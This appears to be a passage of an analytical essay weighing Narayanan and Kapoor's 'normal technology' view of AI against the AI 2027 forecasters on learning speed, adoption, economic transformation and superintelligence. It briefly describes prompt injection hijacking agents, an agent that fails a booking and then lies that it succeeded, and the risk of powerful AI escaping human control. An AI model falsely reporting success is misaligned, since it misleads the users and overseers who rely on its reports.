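Narayanan and Kapoor also question whether a laboratory could tell that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). In an essay written with Lifland and colleagues, they call AGI a joint property of a system and its environment. They had explained why in *AGI is not a milestone*, on AI Snake Oil, using OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Whether an AI outperforms people at their jobs depends partly on what society lets it do, so testing the AI alone in a laboratory can't settle the question.

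Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a medical researcher. To do that job autonomously, an AI would have to run large experiments on people, which they think society shouldn't and won't allow. They conclude that AI can't do the job, however capable it is. They admit that the example is extreme, but they see similar obstacles in virtually every job.

This seems to confuse permission with skill. A human researcher barred from every hospital couldn't do the job either, but nobody would call them incapable. People could also run trials that an AI had designed. The example is more convincing as a point about learning, because an AI that never works with patients misses whatever it would have learned from them. A company can't make up for that by claiming its system would do well if hospitals let it in.

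Narayanan's second example to Cotra was running a successful company, which depends on having an edge over competitors. An AI that everyone can use gives nobody an edge. Cotra accepted that such abilities are relative, but said executives might still have to let AI make all their decisions because every rival was doing so. Narayanan thinks the world is heading that way gradually, over decades, and compares it to how no company could now compete without the internet. So calling the ability relative doesn't rule out the outcome that worries Cotra, and the two mainly disagree about how soon it could happen.

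### Twenty hours at the wheel

In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Alexander notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. He argues that any natural limit on how fast driving can be learned must therefore be very loose. He thinks AI takes longer because of its poor data efficiency, which is how much a learner improves from a given amount of experience. He sees no reason why AI could not become more data-efficient than it is now, or than people, who themselves differ by orders of magnitude. The forecasters therefore treat data efficiency as a number that rises with computing power and better algorithms.

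The twenty hours leave out most of what a teenager has learned. At 14 waking hours a day, a sixteen-year-old has spent about 80,000 hours seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do. One reader of Alexander's reply, who had taught adults to ride motorcycles, suspected that some of the ability is innate. Learners who look where they want to go will make the counterintuitive handlebar movements needed for a turn without being taught them. Another reader recalled a man who reversed the steering on a bicycle and needed eight months to learn to ride it. People seem to learn a task much faster when it fits what they can already do.

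AI can have prior learning too. A system that had already learned to walk in a robot body might learn to drive as quickly as a teenager does. The teenager example is therefore better evidence that earlier learning can help with a new skill than that twenty hours of data are enough. Alexander is right that nothing obvious limits AI's data efficiency to today's level, but neither that nor the teenager example shows that it will improve within months.

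Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to answer him point by point. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that he had mostly talked past them. Their original essay had already given a partial answer, arguing that there may be no single breakthrough that would let AI learn from a few examples in every context. Language models can so far learn only a limited set of tasks from a few examples in a prompt. In the newsletter they also granted that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, since that might produce the general learner they doubt.

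Better data efficiency helps least when the data doesn't exist yet. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that new knowledge about medicine or economic policy will probably require interactions with people and organisations, or even experiments on them, and that societies won't let AI developers increase those quickly. Suppose finding a treatment takes five consecutive two-year trials. An AI that learned five times as much from each trial might need only one, cutting the wait from ten years to two. To cut it further, the AI would have to predict the result without a trial, or the patients would have to respond faster.

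Alexander replies that social knowledge is a skill like any other. Some people advance social science by reading history and talking to others, mostly without formal experiments, and a more data-efficient AI might do it better. He adds that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day and asks how efficient an AI would have to be to learn something useful from them. An AI could probably learn a great deal from them about what people want and how they argue, but they are weaker evidence about the effects of a policy that no country has tried. This limit matters most for discoveries about people and hardly at all for mathematics or code. It slows the forecasters' scenario in some fields but doesn't rule it out, because a superintelligence that needed only a few experiments would still be much faster than human scientists.

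### Observations that would change their minds

Cotra and Narayanan spent much of their conversation looking for evidence that could help decide between their views. Cotra said AI companies seem to hope that an AI that practises 10 million times on video games might then need only 10,000 examples of real work to become a lawyer, instead of 10 million. If a company could collect 100,000 such examples a year, the practice would cut the time needed from a century to about five weeks. Because the difference is so large, both wanted to measure how much skill transfers from practice to real work.

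Narayanan agreed that several results would count against his view:

- Skills from games carry over substantially to open-ended tasks, or developers build truly convincing simulations.
- A laboratory develops a real-world ability with little or no real use. His examples were driving, planning a wedding and drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client.
- A small engineering team builds an agent that is reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell. He called this "super convincing" because he expects cost barriers to fall soon.
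- Inside AI companies, AIs reach the level of team leads, handle purchasing and move significant amounts of money.
- By 2026, a general-purpose personal assistant works well enough that people want to use it.

Cotra didn't name an equally explicit result that would change her mind. She wants more transparency about how AI companies use their own systems, which would help show whether her fears are justified. She also said she would prefer a world in which AI needs billions of data points for each job, because the harms would then appear in smaller forms first. Evidence that AI needs that much data would presumably reassure her, but she didn't set a threshold. Testing this is difficult because outsiders rarely know what a model has trained on, so they can't tell whether it has learned something new or already knew it. A reader of the joint essay from Lifland and colleagues suggested, as a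 rough measure, checking whether AI can handle complex travel bookings after 10 examples instead of 10,000.

They also differed on why agents are unreliable. Narayanan expects the gap between capability and reliability to close slowly, though he says slow progress isn't logically necessary. Cotra thinks one or two missing capabilities may explain most of the gap, particularly noticing and correcting one's own mistakes. An agent that gets each step of a 50-step booking right 99% of the time completes about 61% of bookings. If it also caught and fixed nine out of ten of its mistakes, it would complete about 95%, with no new data about airlines. But one booking in twenty would still go wrong, so an agent could improve this much and remain too unreliable to work unsupervised.

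### The assistant test

The assistant is the easiest of these results for outsiders to check. Cotra proposed it, asking Narayanan about a "fairly general-purpose personal assistant" that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, could send emails and book flights, and was good enough that he would want to use it. He said it would "definitely be a big shift" and would significantly change his evaluation. He listed obstacles that had held such agents back since GPT-4, including unreliability, cost, missing context and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message to hijack the agent. Overcoming all of them within one or two years, even for one application, would make him want to understand how things had changed so quickly.

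The condition is open to argument because it sets no success rate and people differ about what they would trust with a credit card. It also doesn't specify how the company built the assistant. An assistant trained on millions of real bookings would show that the obstacles could be overcome quickly, but it would still fit the claim that AI learns from real use. An assistant trained mainly on games and simulations would be much stronger evidence against Narayanan.

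*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports a related test, published in May. In the first experiment of a project called CRUX, researchers asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded after one manual intervention, which the researchers considered avoidable. At one point it forgot where some credentials were stored. The researchers warn app store operators to prepare for spam, because agents may soon be able to submit apps in large numbers.

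Publishing an app means dealing with another company's real systems, so this is better evidence about practical work than a coding benchmark. In May 2025, AI Snake Oil could still write that nobody had released a useful travel-booking agent. But one success is weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that fails half the time would have an even chance of passing a single trial. The app was also simple, while a personal assistant would have to handle many kinds of task for users who don't want to supervise it. The intervention is a small warning on that point, because people use an assistant partly to avoid having to remember where things are. The result makes such an assistant look more plausible than it did in 2025, but it doesn't meet Cotra's condition, which has a deadline of the end of 2026.

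Booking a flight to Paris, the joint essay's example, is a harder test. An AI passes only if it is no more likely than a human travel agent to book the wrong city. Lifland and colleagues describe an AI that gets distracted while navigating the website, fails to book the flight and then lies that it succeeded. Both camps think this could still happen at the end of 2029. The forecasters expect someone to fix such flaws eventually, plausibly within five years of the November 2025 essay and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will likely take much longer.

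An assistant could therefore satisfy Cotra's condition in 2026 and still fail the Paris test in 2029, since people are willing to use tools that sometimes make mistakes. Failure in 2029 would hardly favour either side, because both allow for it. It would count against the forecasters if AI still booked the wrong city in 2036. A dependable booking agent well before 2030 would count against Narayanan and Kapoor, especially if it had needed little practice on real bookings.

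## How quickly would powerful AI change the economy?

Even a reliable AI assistant would change little until people and firms reorganised their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades in most of the economy, however capable AI becomes. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, superintelligence transforms industry in about a year.

### Caution, hours and institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence begins with software that predicts how individual people will behave. They list about 50 uses, such as predicting who will commit another crime, who is a poor insurance risk and which children face maltreatment. Most of these tools use regression, a decades-old technique that fits a simple formula to a few facts about each person. Few use more complex methods, and none uses a transformer. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that adoption in this kind of work lags decades behind invention.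 The AI Futures Project quotes their evidence at length, then disputes it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason for slow AI adoption, because nobody can test a complicated model in every situation where it will be used. They cite a tool from the medical-records company Epic that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Regulation adds to the delay. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act places strict requirements on high-risk uses. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect adoption to stay slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. But hospitals were already using the sepsis tool when it failed, so it is better evidence that hospitals should be cautious than that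 they are.

Chatbots seem to have spread much faster. In August 2024, less than two years after the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults were using generative AI. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that they were expensive, while anyone can try a chatbot for little or nothing. Narayanan's World Bank slides also include an estimate, from the same research as the 40% figure, that AI use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour spent with AI produced about a quarter more than an hour without it.

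Individual habits change fairly predictably, but reforms that need many organisations to act together can stall for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the problems this causes are now obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made quick, while the real delay is a regulation or some other outside constraint. Faster work may not benefit society much in competitive fields such as law either, because both sides in a lawsuit may simply file more documents.

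### The boldest users

Replying for the AI Futures Project, Alexander first argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the most cautious users, while the boldest ones set the pace of adoption. His example is Grok, the social network X's chatbot. After X released an untested update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X briefly took it down and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

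Alexander considers sepsis predictors and reoffending scores relics of the 2010s. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor had to hold long meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the tool to its own systems and train its doctors. A doctor or lawyer can open a language model in a browser without any of this and consult it like a junior colleague, often against company policy. Alexander cites surveys in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and 62% of programmers already used it to write code. Microsoft's chief executive says AI writes 30% of the company's code.

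Alexander is right that a general-purpose chatbot avoids most of the barriers that slowed the sepsis tool. But his claim that the boldest users set the pace for everyone holds only if those users take business from cautious rivals or already hold a lot of power. If a tenth of firms double their output and the rest stand still, total output rises by only 10%. Alexander relies partly on power. He writes that some government archives still resist computers, but that this matters less than a politician at the top of the same government winning office through his skill with Twitter.

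Companies that deploy AI boldly also risk having to pay for its mistakes. In his debate with Kokotajlo, Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (2025), Narayanan mentioned an Air Canada chatbot that gave passengers wrong information. One passenger lost money and sued, and the airline had to pay. Narayanan says such liability has made companies slow to deploy even simple chatbots, and he expects it to slow more ambitious uses. But liability does little to stop employees from using chatbots privately, which is the kind of adoption Alexander describes.

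### How many doctors use AI?

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a capability, or make it available, to hundreds of millions of people almost at once, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. The two camps' figures for doctors show how much difference this distinction makes.

Alexander, a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making, and says the number feels right. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but the survey counted uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

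Both figures date from around 2024, so growth between the surveys can't explain the gap. Much of the difference probably comes from what the surveys counted. "Clinical decision-making" could include looking up a guideline or checking whether two drugs interact, while the 12% covers only second opinions on a diagnosis. Alexander says that he and his colleagues often type in a treatment plan and ask whether they have missed anything. That would count as clinical decision-making, but perhaps not as a second opinion. If both surveys were accurate and reached similar doctors, at least 64% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions without using it to check diagnoses. Neither figure shows how often doctors used it, so a doctor who tried it once could count the same as one who consults it about every patient.

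The two sides are also making different claims, which can both be right. Alexander argues that doctors adopt AI without waiting for their hospitals, and the 76% figure supports him. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that doctors haven't handed their decisions over to AI. They consider it sensible to use AI even for second opinions, because an unreliable AI can still catch mistakes, and they expect malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation to prevent most irresponsible use. Doctors can start consulting AI quickly and still be slow to let it make decisions. But consulting AI for a few minutes saves little labour, so the large economic effects probably depend on how fast AI takes over decisions.

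Narayanan and Kapoor's other example is the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which work through a problem before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI released them, less than 1% of users used them on any given day. GPT-5 then began choosing automatically when to think, and use rose dramatically. The episode supports their view that product design matters as much as capability. It also suggests that some barriers to diffusion are easy to remove, because this one took a single product change and users didn't have to learn anything.

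The normal-technology critics don't accept a popular chart showing ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months as evidence of rapid adoption. They point out that it had apparently reached only 200 million a year later, and that two months is too short for people to reorganise their work. They accept that AI adoption feels faster than internet adoption did, but attribute this to how new capabilities are released. Internet access became cheaper and faster over several years, which gave people time to learn, whereas new AI capabilities reach everyone at once. People therefore constantly have to decide whether to use them, even if they mostly decide not to.

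### Hours and spending

Alexander responds separately to the low hours of use, arguing in the AI Futures Project's reply that time spent is a poor measure of a technology's importance because the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. He also expects the hours to rise quickly, perhaps just because AI is so cheap. But a few minutes of shopping on Amazon create work for warehouses and delivery drivers. An AI that drafts a letter creates no comparable work, so its effect depends more on how often people use it.

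He also suggests a simpler measure, how much people will pay for AI, which he says is growing historically fast. Spending is harder to dismiss than a count of users, because customers rarely keep paying for something they don't use. But it reflects the gains customers hope for as well as those they have already made, so it can rise for some time before the economy produces much more.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI companies are reluctantly accepting that their success depends on building products and helping customers adopt them. AI as Normal Technology mentions OpenAI engineers who work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on tools that give, for example, personalised advice about pesticides. If AI spread through farming without effort, OpenAI would have little reason to send engineers. But engineers like these may also speed up adoption.

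### Adoption by laboratories, government and the military

Alexander writes in the AI Futures Project's reply that most of the forecasters' case for AI's importance depends on adoption by AI laboratories, the military, and the government, especially politicians and their staff. Their argument therefore doesn't require every firm to adopt AI quickly. Alexander concedes that industry faces more barriers to adoption, particularly where it needs robots and refitted factories.

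The argument is most convincing for the laboratories, where few of the usual obstacles apply. For the government, Alexander cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. He also mentions news reports that AI might have helped set the tariffs President Trump announced in April 2025. The tariff formula made little economic sense, but four popular AI models recommended it when people asked them how to calculate tariffs. The government denies using AI and hasn't said who did the calculation. If officials come to rely on AI, AI could influence the regulations that would otherwise slow its spread.

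As evidence of military adoption, Alexander cites contracts worth $800 million that the Defense Department signed with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in mid-2025. *AI 2027* had not expected this until late 2026. But Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction applies here too. A contract makes AI available to a department without showing that anyone relies on it, and the survey of government employees doesn't distinguish using AI to draft a memo from using it to decide a policy. In *AI 2027* itself, bureaucracy and procurement rules slow military integration in 2026. In the scenario's race ending, the government later deploys AI aggressively throughout the military and policymaking because the system performs so well on tests and because of competition with China.

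The scenario also depends on a fourth group, the customers and investors who pay for the computing. In 2026, OpenBrain takes in $35 billion and spends $40 billion on computing power. If customers bought much less, investors would have to cover a larger loss or OpenBrain would have to run fewer experiments. Diffusion can therefore be slow without stopping the intelligence explosion, but not arbitrarily slow. Another scenario, *a 2032 takeoff story*, posted on the forum LessWrong, relies heavily on this link between sales and computing power. Its AI companies compete in a "deployment race", because more users bring in more money, computing power and training data. It calls the years from 2028 to 2030 the "1% AI Economy".

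### Little change before superintelligence

In reply to the diffusion argument, Kokotajlo accepts that AI is spreading slowly now, but says this is about the speed he predicted. On Bankless, he agreed with Narayanan that the world in 2027 would look more or less like the world in 2025. In *AI 2027*, the wider economy changes only in 2028.

Both sides expect slow diffusion in 2026, so it would be only weak evidence against the scenario and no evidence for it. The forecasters' reply also makes *AI 2027* difficult to test with ordinary economic statistics until very late. If they are right, there will be little time left by then to act on the result.

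The economy in the AI Futures Project's scenario is somewhat less ordinary than Kokotajlo made it sound. In 2026, the stock market rises 30%, the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. In July 2027, OpenBrain releases a cheap model that is better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Hiring of new programmers nearly stops, and start-ups are trying to automate almost every white-collar profession. These changes would be visible before superintelligence, even if they were too small to transform the whole economy.

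Narayanan and Kokotajlo make very different predictions for 2030. Narayanan told Bankless that he expects AI to automate most jobs gradually, task by task, and doesn't foresee large-scale job replacement by 2030. He thinks companionship, education and art will change sooner than the economy, because people can adopt AI in their personal lives without reorganising a firm. Kokotajlo said the world would probably be radically transformed by 2030, though he wasn't confident. He had already moved his estimate for the main events from 2027 towards 2028.

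### Where the one-year estimate comes from

Kokotajlo thinks that once there is an army of superintelligences, a fully automated economy is about a year away, rather than twenty years. He explained the estimate on Bankless and later, in more detail, to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and produces a podcast. He bases it on how fast people have transformed an economy when they badly wanted to, and on how much faster superintelligence could do it.

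His main example of how quickly people can expand production is the United States in the Second World War, when car factories switched to building aircraft and production of some types rose by orders of magnitude. He also mentions Ukraine, which now makes several million drones a year, up from what he guesses was a few hundred a year when the war began. Peacetime industry can grow quickly too. He estimates that computing power for training AI grows about threefold a year, or a hundredfold in a little over four years.

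For the second part, Kokotajlo looks at how much managers differ. SpaceX seems to progress about five times as fast as Boeing. He reasons that if Elon Musk can build up an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, human managers are far from the limit, and a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk, or four times as fast as the others. Overall, he guesses three to five times the wartime speed. At that pace, a transformation that would take three to five years at wartime speed would take one year.

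Narayanan objects that speeding up one step of a job makes another step the bottleneck. The internet let people look up a fact instantly instead of going to a library, but it didn't make knowledge work ten times more productive, as people once expected, because looking up facts was only one step in the work. A surgeon who operates twice as fast doesn't double the number of patients a hospital can treat, because the hospital also needs beds, nurses and anaesthetists. He expects the slowest task to limit each job and the least productive sector to limit the economy.

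Kokotajlo answers that his examples already include these bottlenecks. SpaceX had to design, buy, install and debug equipment just as Boeing did, and its speed already reflects those delays. Wartime factories also faced shortages and regulations. If managers can find ways around obstacles, better managers should find them faster.

This is a reasonable answer to a general complaint about bottlenecks, but it doesn't establish the factor of five. SpaceX works inside an economy that already supplies its metals, electronics and engineers. One company can grow five times faster than its rivals by attracting the best staff and suppliers, but not every company can do that at once. Kokotajlo also chose an exceptionally successful company, which may have been partly lucky. A fivefold gain also requires that no more than a fifth of the wartime schedule was spent on waits that no manager could shorten,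 such as for concrete to set or machinery to arrive. If these waits took up a third of the schedule, the gain could be at most threefold.

The wartime comparison could explain a sudden surge in robot production, because converting a factory moves existing workers and machines from one product to another, often ending production of the first. It fits continued growth less well, because that would require many more factories, mines and power stations, which is why the forecasters rely on robots to build them.

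### From car factories to a robot economy

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a company with superintelligence would probably buy or partner with car factories and convert them to make robots, because robots and cars need similar materials and components. Its first workers would mostly be people. Someone who knew nothing about construction could point a phone at a building site, and an AI would tell them where each part went. The company would then make machines including factory robots, autonomous vehicles, and robots for mining and construction. It would also make machine tools, so the robots could equip more factories to make more robots.

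Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo, pointed out that physical tasks people find easy have proved very hard for robots. Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence would solve this problem quickly. He argues that a machine must be able to do these tasks because people can, and that a superintelligence, by his definition, needs no more practice than a person. He expects manufacturing enough robots to be a bigger bottleneck than controlling them.

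In the scenario, robot production reaches a million a month by the end of 2028. At that rate, building 100 million robots would take more than eight years, which gives some idea of the size of that bottleneck. If the monthly rate doubled every year, it would take just under three. A robot that works day and night could replace more than one person, and much office work needs no robot at all. Even so, production on this scale looks more like an enormous new industry than the fully automated economy that Kokotajlo expects in about a year. Either could be called "transforming the economy", but the new industry is much easier to believe.

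He also argues that a robot economy could eventually double every few weeks or even every few hours. The laws of physics allow this, since grass doubles in weeks and algae in hours. He means this as an upper bound, not a forecast for 2028. The bound is loose because a robot economy would have to make computer chips and all the equipment needed to produce them, while grass only has to make more grass. The comparison therefore gives no reason to expect very short doubling times soon.

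Some critics have proposed specific physical limits, such as the supply of lithium. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he had looked into several minerals and found none scarce enough to change his forecast, although he couldn't remember which ones. He would take a specific bottleneck more seriously than a general claim that friction will slow things down. That seems fair, but a project can also be slow because it needs thousands of ordinary things in the right order, even if none of them is scarce.

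In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander identifies two delays: the time needed to build factories and the time added by regulations. He treats these separately from limits on AI research, such as computing power. Sceptics who take both kinds of limit seriously expect a long feedback cycle between better AI and a more automated economy. In *AI 2027*, the research finishes first, so superintelligence is available to help with the factories. If the research itself needed new factories or much wider use of AI, it would not finish first, and most of the case for a one-year transformation would fail.

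Robots also complicate the race with China. *AI 2027* gives the United States a large lead in computing power, but *a 2032 takeoff story* has China five times ahead in energy, talent and robots by 2028–2030, and five times behind in capital and computing power. Household robots in that story are by then only about as reliable and widespread as Waymo's driverless cars were in 2025. If China had such a manufacturing advantage, the country with the best AI might not be the one that could build robots fastest.

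### Would governments allow it?

A superintelligence could design a factory in days but still have to wait years for a permit. *AI 2027* avoids this delay with special economic zones that are exempt from regulation. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo how much lobbying, regulation and people's slowness to learn would delay the transformation. He said "enormously" and added that this was why it took a whole year. He expects governments to accept the zones because a country without a robot industry would lose wars to one that had it, and leaders who didn't see this would be told by their own AIs. Investors would also press for the zones, since they would already have earned back their investment in superintelligence many times over.

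Narayanan replied on Bankless that all of this is a choice. Treating AI as a wartime emergency could mean suspending civil liberties and, in a real sense, democracy. He believes governments would do it only if each side assumed the other was about to, so forecasts like *AI 2027* could help cause the race they warn about. If AIs ever ran the factories, held legal authority and owned wealth, he would consider the political battle already lost, even without a catastrophe. He thinks the public is worried enough about AI to resist that, and that AI companies are less powerful than they seem.

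Kokotajlo says that if he ever regrets *AI 2027*, it will probably be because the forecast was self-fulfilling. He published anyway because AI companies already expect something like the scenario and would lobby for it regardless. He also agrees that handing the economy to superintelligence would be dangerous, but predicts that if Narayanan objected in 2028, the President and other powerful people would shout him down by pointing to China. Kokotajlo would rather intervene before superintelligence exists, because afterwards its owners would have a valuable product and a great deal of influence.

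In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises scenarios in which people passively let AI take over, and gives examples of organised resistance to technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did the same in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. The effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, but Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He mainly criticises scenarios of gradual decline, and thinks the American–Chinese arms race in *AI 2027* may be closer to reality.

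Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds, because their laws and institutions differ. These differences would slow diffusion worldwide but add to the pressure Kokotajlo describes, since any government that held back would see another moving ahead.

The forecasters' own war games suggest that a race isn't the only likely outcome. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in probably most of them, the players representing the United States, China and other countries strongly wanted a deal to limit AI. The main obstacle was that neither side could check whether the other was cheating. He wants more research on hardware that could track AI chips and show what they are doing. If such hardware worked, governments would have less reason to create the special zones, and the one-year transformation would lose the political conditions it depends on.

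## Is the scenario's superintelligence coherent and possible?

A one-year transformation of the economy needs superintelligence to direct it, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there can be such a thing. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they call superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives three reasons:

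- No single scale measures intelligence.
- Power over the environment matters, and intelligence is a poor guide to it.
- In many tasks, people with good tools already do about as well as anyone could.

Only the claim about people with tools predicts something that AI will fail to do, so most of the evidence concerns that claim.

### Ranking minds on one scale

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the popular picture of superintelligence, which ranks species by intelligence along a line and puts AI far beyond humans. They argue that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to compare species, let alone measure it with one number.

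Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, cites a parody. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) is a mock proof that no machine can be larger than a person. It argues that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because the phrase could refer to height, volume, weight or perhaps the logarithm of girth times the square of height. Alexander adds the example of a snake that is 40 feet long and six inches wide. He says these puzzles matter only in odd cases, and that a jumbo jet is still larger than a human. He thinks intelligence works the same way. Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, even if it may be pointless to ask whether he was smarter than Einstein.

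The parody is effective against the argument that a quantity without an agreed measure can't have clear extremes, but it doesn't show that AI will be one of those extremes. A jet is bigger than a person in every dimension, whereas AI's abilities have so far been very uneven. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for a research project and then forgot their instructions. Garfinkel and colleagues admit in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions", and today's AI may likewise exceed humans only in some abilities.

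### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to talk about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. In that sense, Narayanan and Kapoor say, modern humans are already superintelligent compared with people who lived before technology.

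Narayanan and Kapoor divide the worry about ever more capable AI into two steps: capable AI gains power, and powerful AI escapes human control. They think people can prevent the first step. Kokotajlo agreed on the Bankless podcast that capability and power are separable in principle, but he expects a company with superintelligence to talk the government into granting it power soon afterwards. Whether ordinary controls could keep capability and power separate depends more on institutions and security than on intelligence.

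Separating capability from power is useful, since the best chess programs are far better than any human player and have no power. But the history of technology doesn't show that intelligence is unimportant, because something about human brains made the accumulation of knowledge possible. Chimpanzees have had as long as people to invent tools and pass them on, but they haven't developed advanced technology. If an AI could invent and use tools faster than people, the same history would suggest that it could become powerful quickly, provided people let it. Alexander isn't sure that the two sides really disagree here, since Narayanan and Kapoor end up discussing dangerously capable AI.

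### Why writing isn't like chess

Narayanan told Bankless that most tasks are like writing and few are like chess. In chess, calculating ability limits how well someone plays, so a computer that calculates more can win by a huge margin. A human who teams up with a strong chess program can hardly do better than play the moves it recommends.

More calculation helps a writer much less. People disagree about what good writing is, so there is no clear target to exceed. Writers also need knowledge of the world, some of which comes only from experiments or contact with people. Narayanan also thinks there is a limit to how persuasive any text can be. A million copies of an AI running at 50 times human speed would still face all these limits. When a real-world job needs superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part with a narrow tool and people keep overall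 control.

For tasks such as predicting elections, Narayanan and Kapoor add the idea of irreducible error, which is the error that remains because the outcome is partly random. A standard way of marking forecasts, the Brier score, makes this exact. It counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and squares the difference between that number and the forecast, so lower scores are better. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is

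p(1 − p) + (p − f)²

Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. A perfect forecaster says 70% and still expects a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better, because nobody can know whether the candidate will win. A forecaster who says 60% expects 0.22. The perfect forecaster's expected score is therefore less than 5% better, however intelligent that forecaster is.

The limit depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a private poll is equally likely to show that a candidate has a 90% or a 50% chance of winning. Someone who sees the poll expects an average score of 0.17. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in AI as Normal Technology, writing that irreducible error isn't a fixed number and that better polling improves forecasts. They claim that forecasting takes little computation, so a trained team with fairly simple tools can get almost everything out of the available data. That would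 be wrong if finding and reading the data took more work than people could do in time.

### A small lead at everything

The superintelligence in *AI 2027* has to be much better than the best humans. On Bankless, Kokotajlo defined superintelligence more weakly, as an AI agent that is better than the best humans at every relevant cognitive task, even if only slightly. If writing has a ceiling just above the best human writer, an AI can meet this definition for writing by getting a little closer to the ceiling than that writer. The definition also doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, because it compares AI with people one task at a time.

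That makes the idea coherent, though still hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that forecasters avoid ambiguity by defining milestones as narrow skills. One question on the forecasting site Metaculus defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040, but Narayanan and Kapoor think exams, like coding benchmarks, are a poor guide to real work. Kokotajlo's definition avoids that weakness by covering every relevant task, but someone still has to decide which tasks are relevant and how to judge them.

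Narayanan asked why a small lead would cause dramatic acceleration. If people got slightly better at something, he said, nobody would expect the economy to become ten times larger. Kokotajlo replied that AIs would also be faster and more numerous. His 25-fold speed-up for AI research comes largely from having many fast copies of a good researcher. He also imagined a million aliens landing on Earth, each slightly better than the best human at everything, with a population that doubles every six months. He said they would outnumber humanity within a few years. At that rate, it would take about 13 doublings, or six and a half years.

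This is a good answer, but it leaves Narayanan partly right, because the small lead in quality contributes little to the result. A million aliens exactly as good as the best humans would be almost as alarming. The result depends mainly on how cheaply a company can copy top-level ability and what limits the copies. Narayanan objects that letting groups of AI systems act unsupervised would be a choice, the same objection he makes to the special economic zones. Kokotajlo says that acting autonomously is one of the tasks in his definition, so a superintelligence would do it better than any person. His reply addresses how well the AI would act on its own, but not whether anyone would let it.

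### Is the best person near the limit?

Kokotajlo expects AI to outperform the best people by a wide margin in many fields. He reasons, as he does about research skill, that if performance is heavy-tailed, with a few people far ahead of everyone else, the limit probably isn't just above the best person so far. He suggests that a very good worker might finish a job in half the time a typical professional takes, and the best in the world in a quarter. If the top performers were bunched together, he would take that as a sign that they were approaching a limit.

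Alexander argues that larger populations produce better champions. The best person in a city of a million will beat the best in a village of 100, and the best in the world will beat both. Better methods push performance further, as steroids did in baseball. He says treating the current champion as the limit is like seeing that the fastest human runs 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light.

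The fact that a city has a better champion than a village shows very little about how close either champion is to the limit of ability. Suppose people's scores are spread evenly between 0 and a hard limit of 100. The best of a village of 100 people will score about 99 on average, and the best of a city of a million about 99.9999, so both are practically at the limit. Now suppose instead that every tenfold increase in population doubles the best score. The city's champion is then 16 times better than the village's, and the scores show no sign of a limit. Only the size of the gaps distinguishes the two cases, so Kokotajlo's version of the argument is much stronger than Alexander's.

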